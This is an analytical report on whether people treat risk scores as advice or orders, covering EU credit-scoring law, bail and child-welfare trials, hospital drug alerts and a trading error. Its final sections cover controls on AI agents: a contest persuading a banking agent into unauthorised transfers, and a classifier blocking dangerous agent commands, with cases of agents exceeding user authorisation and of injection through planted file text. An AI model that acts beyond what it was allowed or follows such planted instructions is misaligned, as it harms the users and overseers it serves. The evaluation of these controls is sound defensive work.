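| How the lender treats a poor score | EU, after SCHUFA | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses the loan with no human involvement | Automated | Automated | Automated |
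| A clerk signs every refusal without opening the file | Automated, at least at the agency | Automated | Automated |
| An officer with authority to lend studies every file and still refuses almost everyone | Probably automated at the agency | Probably not automated | Not automated |
| An officer with authority to lend studies every file and often grants the loan | Probably not automated | Not automated | Not automated |

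The tests differ when an officer studies every file and still refuses almost every applicant with a poor score. The British and Californian tests depend mainly on what the reviewer does and can do, while the EU test depends on what usually happens to applicants with poor scores. A lender can meet the Californian test by training its staff and giving them authority, so it can know in advance whether it complies. But it could also meet that test by paying for thorough reviews that never change a result. The EU test would cover that lender, but it might also cover one whose officers follow an accurate score because they have checked the files and agree with it.

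### The power to disregard and the power to stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and watch for their own tendency to trust the output too much. The overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. These requirements apply whether or not a particular decision was automated.

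An overseer can disregard an output, which can help one applicant, or stop the system, which affects everyone it is processing. Neither power is a blocking control, because the system continues by default until somebody intervenes. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This is a blocking control if the organisation cannot act without the confirmations.

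The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. Article 14 would therefore apply to an AI system that produced scores like OQ's, but not to fraud software like Kroo's, even if Kroo were in the EU.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

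### Proposed changes to Article 22

The EU may also change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a separate package, also known as the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also make it easier for a company to claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract.

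The national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early Council compromise had apparently dropped the change to Article 22's structure. The point about contracts still appeared in a working draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), which contains a passage suggesting that a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This would help a lender that wanted to rely on the contract exception, but it would not affect whether a score is a decision.

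The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, and the two can start negotiating only after that. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, as the CJEU interpreted it in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases.

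### Whether anyone could depart from the output, and did

It mattered to OQ whether anyone at the lender could have granted the loan despite SCHUFA's score, and whether anyone there ever did so in cases like hers. Learning that the score was a probability rather than a decision would not have helped her.

The reliance view challenges each of the others. If a lender habitually relies on a score, the score can become one of Lavi's strict conditions without any change to the software. Decision theorists would attribute the decision to whoever set the threshold, but that person may never have seen OQ's data. The engineers' test would exclude SCHUFA.

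Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that people be able to depart from an output, while the SCHUFA judgment depends on what lenders do in practice. Experiments and case records can show how often people depart from scores, but a low rate does not prove that anyone is at fault, since the score may be right. Whether the output is a block or a score also does not settle what happens to the person affected. Kroo's software blocked Mr H's account outright, and the bank lifted the block the same day. OQ's lender received only a probability, but the courts were still dealing with her complaint five years after she made it.

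## Whether people treat risk scores as advice or as orders

OQ's lender was free to ignore SCHUFA's score, but lenders rarely granted loans to applicants with low scores. A score has no effect if everyone ignores it, but when people always follow it, it effectively determines the decision, whatever its designers call it. Counting overrides, the cases in which someone departs from the score's recommendation, can help show how people treat it. The count is easy to misread, though, because people who agree with a score make the same decisions as people who obey it.

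The best evidence comes from American courts and child protection agencies. Some of them hid the score from officials in a random half of cases, which shows how those officials decide without it.

### The Dane County trial

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether the person can go free on a signed promise to return to court or must first deposit money (cash bail). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge a printout from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment if the case number was even, and nothing if it was odd. The tool used the person's age and criminal history to grade the risks of a missed court date and of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flagged any raised risk of violence and recommended either release on a promise or cash bail. The judge could ignore the printout. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*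 (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases and found that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations. The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had the printout and in 69.9% when the judge had not seen the recommendation, so only the difference of 5.6 percentage points is evidence of influence.

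Without the printout, the judge and the tool disagreed in 30.1% of cases. If seeing the printout never led the judge to depart from a recommendation, it led the judge to follow the tool in about 19% of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed (5.6 divided by 30.1).

The overall override rate was 24.5%, but the rate differed widely between the two kinds of recommendation. The judge overrode 11% of the recommendations to release someone on a promise and 48% of those to impose cash bail.

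*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that these early data cover only one judge, and reassigns some of the cases to simulated judges to study how a trial's design can bias its measured effect. For example, a judge who sees the score in half of all cases may learn what raises it and apply that to the other half, in which case the trial would understate the score's influence.

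*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, the share released on a promise fell from 58% without the printout to 45% with it. But new criminal activity was almost the same in the two groups, at 27% of cases without the printout and 28% with it. The researchers' best guesses are that the scores did not separate high and low risks well, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had already announced, in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that the county would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

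An override rate also cannot show whether the overrides were mistakes. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done after release on a promise. Random assignment solves part of this problem because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would offend if released on a promise. If one group has two percentage points more people who offended after such a release, it must have two points fewer on whom the judge correctly imposed cash bail. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

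Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout did not improve the judge's accuracy, and that following every recommendation would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. They reached the same conclusions in the version published in 2025. On this evidence, the judge was right not to treat the recommendations as orders.

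### Utah, Kentucky and Virginia

A newer trial of the same tool, in four Utah counties, shows how little can be learned from a raw override rate. Utah's judges decide on bail from the case file, without a hearing. In the 9,855 cases studied (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*), judges who disagreed with the tool were usually harsher. Without the printout, they imposed cash bail where the tool recommended release in 52.7% of all cases and did the reverse in 5.0%, so they agreed with the tool about 42% of the time. With the printout, these figures were 46.1% and 5.6%, and agreement rose to about 48%.

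The Utah judges overrode the tool about twice as often as the judge in Dane County, but the printout raised agreement with the tool by about six percentage points in both places. Someone who saw only the override rates might wrongly conclude that the Dane County judge deferred to the tool and the Utah judges ignored it.

Imai and colleagues also explain why a sensible judge might depart from an accurate risk score. The score predicts what will happen if the judge does not intervene, but not how much an intervention would change the outcome. Suppose two people each have a 30% risk of rearrest, and bail would lower the first person's risk to 10% but leave the second's unchanged. A judge would probably be right to impose bail on only the first, even though their scores are equal. Whether the printout improved decisions in Utah depends partly on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. Decisions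 made with the printout were more lenient on average, so they look better the more harmful one thinks cash bail is.

Kentucky has used pretrial risk scores since 1976, and in 2011 it became one of the first states to require judges to consider them, as The Intercept (2020) reports. The law was meant to reduce incarceration. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the share of defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations, but it rose by 4. Kentucky did not withhold the recommendations at random, so other changes could have affected the figure, but judges do not appear to have treated the scores as orders.

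The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode the tool more often for Black defendants than for white ones when it rated them low or moderate risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises an early version of Albright's study and adds that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more. Both patterns widened the racial gap in incarceration, so judges' discretion offset part of the benefit that uniform advice might have had.

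Albright also separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. An article from the Minneapolis Fed explains that this was possible because Kentucky's judges already had the scores when the state added recommendations in 2011. Albright proposes that a recommendation can change how much blame a judge takes for a mistake. If someone commits a crime after being released, the judge has some protection from blame if release was recommended, but takes the blame alone if the release went against the recommendation. A judge might therefore follow a recommendation without trusting the score any more than before.

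Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But judges were more lenient with young defendants, even though youth raises the score, because they tend to see young people as less to blame. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

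Overriding a score out of leniency towards the young is different from overriding it because of a disagreement about risk. A Virginia judge could accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust, in which case a more accurate score would not change the judge's mind.

### One score with two kinds of authority

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, treated a tool's risk scores as advice in one range and as something close to an order in another. Since August 2016, its child protection hotline has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of items of administrative data to score each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Staff then either "screen in" the report, meaning a social worker investigates the family, or screen it out. The county replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018.

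For most scores in the first version, a call worker could either start an investigation or close the case. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, however, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. Process-safety engineers would recognise this human-operated block as a barrier. It applied only to closing a case, and a worker could always start an investigation. Separately, the law required staff to investigate certain allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the score.

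The county later added a default for low scores. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a paper from the county's human services department, explains that if the score is 12 or below and every child is at least 7, the software pre-selects "screen out". Supervisors can override both defaults "and do so regularly".

The word "mandatory" was therefore misleading. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed only 61% of these flags between December 2016 and November 2018. Still, the flags may have had more influence than the advice given to judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, excluding cases in which staff had no choice. The share of cases staff investigated among those at or above the mandatory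 threshold rose from 58% before the tool, when the threshold was not yet in use, to 71% after. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, so staff had changed which families they investigated.

The last column of this table shows how much of the original disagreement disappeared once people could see the recommendation.

| | Agreement without the tool's output | Agreement with it | Share of disagreement removed |
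|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, all recommendations | 69.9% | 75.5% | 19% |
| Utah, all recommendations | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| Allegheny County, cases above the mandatory threshold | 58% | 71% | 31% |

The Allegheny figure is weaker evidence than the other two because it compares two periods instead of two random groups. It also covers only the highest scores, where the case for investigating may have been clearest. Still, having to ask a supervisor makes an override more work, so the requirement probably has some effect.

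### When the displayed score was wrong

A software fault allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to test for deference more directly. During the tool's first 17 months, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the model would have given with correct data. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant deliberately showing staff false information about children at risk.

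Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, cases with the same score would have had the same chance of investigation, whether or not the score was correct. The investigations suggest that staff had good reasons for their choices. In that range, more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

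Staff were worse at noticing when a score was too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff clearly corrected for this only among the highest displayed scores. Staff investigated 66% of all cases flagged as mandatory and 57% of those flagged by mistake. The flag may have pushed staff into needless investigations. But many of the mistakenly flagged cases may have had true scores only just below the threshold, and staff might have investigated them anyway. Testing which explanation is right would require similar cases that were never flagged.

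Another result makes the 31% in the table less certain. When a case should have been flagged but the screen showed a much lower score, staff investigated it about as often as a correctly flagged case. The flag itself is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise from 58% to 71%. Managers may have changed their priorities when they introduced the tool, or staff may have started to read the case records differently. The comparison is rough, though, because large scoring errors were uncommon.

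Conditions in Allegheny County also helped staff override scores well. They could still look up the correct records, and they had done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. A bank officer who sees only a SCHUFA score has much less to check it against.

### Overrides and racial disparities

Judges' overrides widened a racial gap in Kentucky, but staff in Allegheny County investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than the tool alone would have. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) corrects the figures that Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues first reported in 2022, using better data the county later sent them. From 2016 to 2018, investigating every child the tool rated high risk would have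 meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who used the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

The comparison is imperfect because staff would have investigated many more children of both races under the hypothetical rule. But a much narrower rule would also have produced a larger gap. If staff had investigated only the children above the mandatory threshold, the rates would have been 32.5% for Black children and 20.8% for white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

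The overrides mostly prevented the tool from widening racial disparities. Staff and tool together did not greatly reduce the disparity that existed before the tool, when staff investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points.

The new data also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it. The original analysis put the tool ahead (51.0% to 46.5%), but the corrected one put it behind (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also doubt that the measure is fair, because it tests staff on the outcomes the tool predicts, and staff were often trying to judge something else, such as whether a child was in danger now.

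### A score can matter even if nobody follows it

A low override rate can make a score seem more influential than it is, and a trial in Colorado shows that a high one can hide the score's influence. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025, revised February 2026) followed 4,681 children whose cases reached a county's child protection teams between November 2020 and March 2022. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care. They did not have to look at it, but the teams' notes show that they did in at least 73% of cases.

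The teams investigated about 30% of reports. Whether or not they could see the scores, they were hardly more likely to investigate a child with a high score than one with a low score. Children whose teams had access to the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, even though a count of overrides would make it look as if the teams had ignored it. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations. The fall in the index was only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and the researchers had specified the index's parts in advance but not the index itself.

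The teams seem to have used the score as a prompt to think about the family's history. When they had it, their notes mentioned siblings and custody more often, and distinguished more often between old and new concerns. They also chose better which families to investigate, with investigators finding injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the teams had no score. The score did not take the current allegation into account, so the teams had important information that it lacked. Many high-scoring families had also had a recent investigation, and another visit might have achieved little. Imai and colleagues make the same point about bail.

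Grimon and Mills also considered whether a mandatory threshold like Allegheny County's would have helped. When teams worked without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. A rule requiring an investigation might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the difference was only about 0.1, so in this county a mandatory rule would have added little to the benefit of using the score as advice. Following the score alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children.

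People may need feedback to use advice this well. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people learn when to trust AI advice by seeing the correct answer after each case, and that studies without this feedback may underestimate how well people can use the advice. Officials often get one-sided feedback. A judge may hear that a released person committed a crime, but never learns whether someone held in jail would have committed one if released.

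An organisation can test whether its staff defer to a score by borrowing the Dane County design and hiding the score from them in a small random sample of cases. If that is too risky, staff can record a provisional decision before they see the score, although this might make them more reluctant to change their minds. A lender could use either method to find out whether it "draws strongly" on a credit score in the sense of the SCHUFA judgment. It is also unclear whether software developers who approve nearly every permission request from an AI agent are deferring to it. The simplest test is to include a harmless imitation of a request that they ought to refuse.

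## Whether blocking prevents more harm than it causes

Developers who approve nearly every request from an AI agent might do better to let software block the dangerous ones. But a false block can also do damage, as Isabel found when her bank cut off her card. Hardly any studies count both the harms that blocking prevents and the harmless actions it stops. The clearest evidence of harm from blocking comes from hospitals, where a block on a dangerous drug combination delayed treatment that some patients needed.

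### A hard stop on two drugs

Many hospital doctors order drugs through software that checks each order against the patient's other prescriptions. If the software finds a problem, it can issue a hard stop, which the doctor cannot override, or a soft stop, which is a warning the doctor can dismiss. Doctors dismiss soft stops very often, so Strom, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, tested a stronger control.

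The trial tested a "nearly hard stop" on combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Together, the drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. From August 2006, Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to either the hard stop or standard practice. The team counted it as the desired response if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, which happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the standard-practice group.

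After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had received necessary treatment late, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None were harmed, although International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days.

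If clinicians in the hard-stop group had dropped orders at the same rate as the others, they would have dropped about 26. They dropped 111, so the stop accounts for about 85, or roughly 21 for each patient whose treatment was delayed. Comparing expected harms, as in decision theory, the stop was worth having if each dropped order prevented, on average, more than one twenty-first of the harm of a delay. We can't tell from the published figures whether it did, because they don't include how many patients avoided a bleed. The measure of success is also flawed, because a clinician who dropped a drug the patient urgently needed would count as having responded well.

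The hard stop tested whether an order would combine two named drugs, which required no estimate, and nothing suggests that it got this wrong. The delays happened because the rule did not account for the few patients who needed the drug despite the risk.

Most research on prescribing alerts is more encouraging. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Most of those that looked at patients' health also reported a benefit. The review mentions two exceptions, Strom's trial and a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. In both cases the alert discouraged a treatment that some patients may have needed.

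There is less evidence that hard stops work better than soft ones. HealthITAnalytics, a trade publication, describes a review of hard stops in which only a handful of studies compared the two directly, and one of these found no difference. In another study, clinicians accepted the hard stops, probably because they rarely encountered one. The review concluded that hospitals should use hard stops, but test them with the people who will encounter them and look carefully for harm.

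### Prompts that leave the order to the doctor

A soft stop can change what doctors do if it gives them useful information at the right moment. Up to 40% of hospital patients receive broad-spectrum antibiotics despite a low risk of a resistant infection, and this overuse encourages resistance. *INSPIRE Trial* describes an experiment with skin infections in 92 hospitals. In a randomly chosen group of them, a doctor who ordered a broad-spectrum antibiotic could receive a prompt estimating that patient's risk of a resistant infection. If the risk was below 10%, the prompt recommended a narrower drug. The doctor could still place the original order.

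*Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports the results. In the hospitals with prompts, treatment with broad-spectrum antibiotics in the first days of a stay fell from 496 to 359 days per 1,000, compared with a fall from 512 to 489 in the other hospitals. The researchers put the relative reduction at 28%. The risk score had a large effect on what doctors did, although it blocked nothing.

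The prompts also seem to have done little harm. Patients in both groups stayed in hospital for about six and a half days on average. The result for intensive care is less clear. Patients in the hospitals with prompts moved to intensive care at an estimated 14% higher rate, with a margin of error from no increase to 31%. The researchers saw no evidence that the prompts made care worse, but the trial does not completely rule it out.

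The fall in prescribing cannot be attributed to the prompts alone. The hospitals also gave doctors feedback and education, according to *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection*, which reports another trial in the same series. That trial also found less use of broad-spectrum antibiotics and no change in length of stay or time to intensive care.

*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a smaller trial of alerts about a newer group of drugs that prevent blood clots. Prescribers changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts (34.2%), which the designers attribute to careful testing and to using only alerts that reflected a clear medical consensus. The researchers also found that when a prescriber corrected an order, the hospital's records did not keep the original. Until they fixed this, the mistakes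 caught by the alerts were missing from the records.

### Citigroup's mistaken order

A trading error in London on 2 May 2022 tested both hard and soft stops. A trader at the bank Citigroup wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The software had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units, each worth about $7,700. The trader typed 58 million into the units field and created a basket worth $444 billion.

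Two regulators later fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in British markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, monitors whether large banks are financially sound. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explain what each of Citigroup's controls did that morning.

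The software showed the trader a pop-up with 711 warnings, and only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of them reported hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the list. The hard blocks still cancelled 58 of the 349 orders in the basket. A second pop-up then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

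| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended them after they had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Nothing stopped them until the trader noticed | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trading system sold the shares gradually, so it had sold only $1.4 billion worth when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders, about 14 minutes after sending them. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

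One click dismissed more than 600 warnings, but nobody could dismiss the hard blocks. This is some evidence for hard blocks, but the warnings were also exceptionally bad. The most useful one should have shown that the basket was worth far more than a soft limit of $100 million. Because a data feed had failed, it showed only that the software could not find the value, and it appeared at the bottom of the list. The same failure affected the field the trader used to check the order, which showed minus 58,000,000, close enough to the expected figure to be reassuring.

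The hard blocks let through 291 of the 349 orders, even though the whole basket was a mistake. The main limit was $2 billion for each company's shares, and the average order was below it, at about $1.3 billion. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had introduced it in London.

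Limits can also become outdated. One control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and never reviewed it. On the day of the mistake it suspended only 8 orders.

The PRA found other cases in which Citigroup's hard limits were weaker than they appeared. In a different trading system, traders had changed a limit about 985 times in just over a year without knowing they needed approval, and without getting it. In May 2021 a software bug switched off a check for duplicate orders, and the bank's systems generated more than a million orders for one company's shares. The stock exchange noticed before the bank did, because the disabled check could not raise an alarm. Neither control met the conditions set out earlier, because traders could change the limit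 that was meant to restrain them and nobody was testing the duplicate-order check.

Within two weeks of the mistaken order, Citigroup introduced a hard limit of $4 billion on each basket in London and cut the limit for each company's shares to $250 million. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it is 69 times the value the trader meant to enter. A much lower limit could stop legitimate trades, since the client's request behind this order was worth about $1.1 billion.

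The regulators did not report how many legitimate orders Citigroup's hard blocks stop, so the case shows the harm from bad orders that get through much better than the harm from false blocks. It may also make warnings look worse than they are, because regulators don't write reports about bad orders that traders cancel after reading a warning. But Citigroup could not have shown that its warnings worked, because its auditors had found in 2020 that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode them.

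### A contest against a strict policy

Uchibeke's company runs a public contest in which people try to persuade an AI banking agent to make transfers it should not make. A language model handles the conversation and can request transfers. A deterministic policy, designed to have the five properties described earlier, allows or blocks each request.

On the easiest level, with a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. On the hardest level, with a strict policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody won the $5,000 prize. Uchibeke presents this as evidence that a deterministic check works where a model's judgement fails.

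The first figure does show that the model's judgement was a poor defence. The permissive policy denied only 5 of the 586 requests that reached it, so the model was almost the only obstacle. The model declined to request a transfer in about a quarter of attempts (202).

The second figure is harder to interpret because the paper describes the strict policy in two ways. In the results section, the policy has "zero capabilities" and a limit of $0, so it blocked every transfer. A later passage describes it as permitting transfers to approved recipients within set limits.

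The recorded reasons for denial do not fully match the first description. Under Uchibeke's algorithm, a policy with no capabilities should deny any valid request as an "unknown capability". The strict policy denied 1,911 requests, but the whole contest produced only 1,453 "unknown capability" denials. Another 150 of the strict policy's denials were for malformed requests. At least 308 must therefore have had another reason, so the policy may have allowed some actions for part of the contest.

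If the policy permitted some transfers, the result shows that 879 attempts failed to turn those permissions into an unauthorised payment. If it permitted none, persuasion could not have worked, however weak the model was, and an attacker could have won only by bypassing the check. The result would then be some evidence that the check was hard to bypass, although most participants seem to have relied on persuasion instead of technical attacks. A bank could stop the same persuasion by not connecting the agent to its payment system.

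Uchibeke did not measure how much useful work the strict policy prevented, because nobody tested the agent with legitimate transfers. Participants also chose which level to attempt, and the hardest one attracted more persistent people. A better test would run both attacks and ordinary requests through the same policy and report how many attacks it allowed and how many ordinary requests it blocked.

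### A model that blocks commands

Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error from a system that blocks actions based on an estimate. Its AI agent Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the developer's permission before running commands or changing files. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have instead started in "auto mode", in which a separate model, called the classifier, checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

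Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This does not prove that they were careless, because if 1 prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. The same users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve.

Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people were checking the prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

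Having a person also check every command would have added very little to the classifier's protection. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused only 6, or 5%. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. The commands the classifier missed probably looked harmless to people too, so the two checks shared some of their failures, as the layers of protection at fuel depots did.

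The testers may have been less careful than real developers because they were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose. They knew they were in a study, though not what it measured, and knowing this could have made them more careful or more trusting. The study tested each person on only one dangerous command, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

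Data from real use point in the same direction but are weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even with no difference in actual harm.

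Frequent prompts also led users to turn them off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allowed some commands without asking. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything, for example by letting the agent run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A control so strict that people turn it off may therefore check fewer actions than a less strict one that they leave on. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules because they would let the agent bypass the classifier.

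### How many blocks are correct

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains how the classifier decides which actions to block. The classifier does not check actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, or edits to files inside the project. Every other action goes through a fast first stage, which makes a yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage reasons about it at more length and can overrule that decision.

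The classifier receives the user's messages and the action the agent is attempting, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing approval, and makes it harder for an attacker to gain approval by planting a message in a file. It partly addresses the problem of forged permission, which produced a misleading risk score in the experiment Zabolotnii cites.

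Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. That 17% is about 9 of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the second stage raised the share missed from 1.8% to 5.7%.

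Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks may be mistakes even with a false-block rate as low as 0.4%. The table shows what these rates would mean if 1 call in 1,000 were dangerous. We assumed that proportion because Anthropic does not publish one.

| For every 100,000 calls | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls blocked, out of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 99,900 | about 8,490 | about 400 |
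| Share of blocks that are correct | about 1 in 92 | about 1 in 6 |

With both stages, the classifier would make about five false blocks for each correct one. About 1 block in 49 would be correct if 1 call in 10,000 were dangerous, rising to about two-thirds of blocks if 1 call in 100 were dangerous.

False blocks can inflate the block rates reported by companies that use auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an analysis by the payroll company Gusto in which roughly 10% of sessions included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto would need to check how many of the blocks were correct.

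In the example, the second stage misses about 10 more dangerous calls but avoids about 8,100 false blocks, so it is worth having unless a missed harm is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. A false block in Claude Code normally does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. Deleting a company's production database could easily be more than 780 times as bad as a retry, which seems to favour using the first stage alone.

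That conclusion holds only if each false block still does little harm as the number of blocks grows. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and returns to asking the user. An agent doing nothing dangerous would reach 20 blocks after about 235 calls at the first stage's rate of 8.5%, or about 5,000 calls at 0.4%. The user would then have to answer prompts again, which the testers did badly.

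Most of the missed harms that Anthropic examined occurred because the classifier wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to an action, although it usually recognised that the action was dangerous. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed software change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The request is related to the action but does not authorise it. Authority is the kind of condition that Ciappa would make a strict requirement, but the classifier has to estimate it from ordinary conversation.

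Anthropic accepts that its classifier is probably worse than a developer who checks every command carefully, and it still recommends human review for important changes to live systems. But most users were approving nearly everything or switching the checks off, so for them the fair comparison is with those habits. The evidence favours the classifier over both, though much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the product.

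### Repairing rules and estimates

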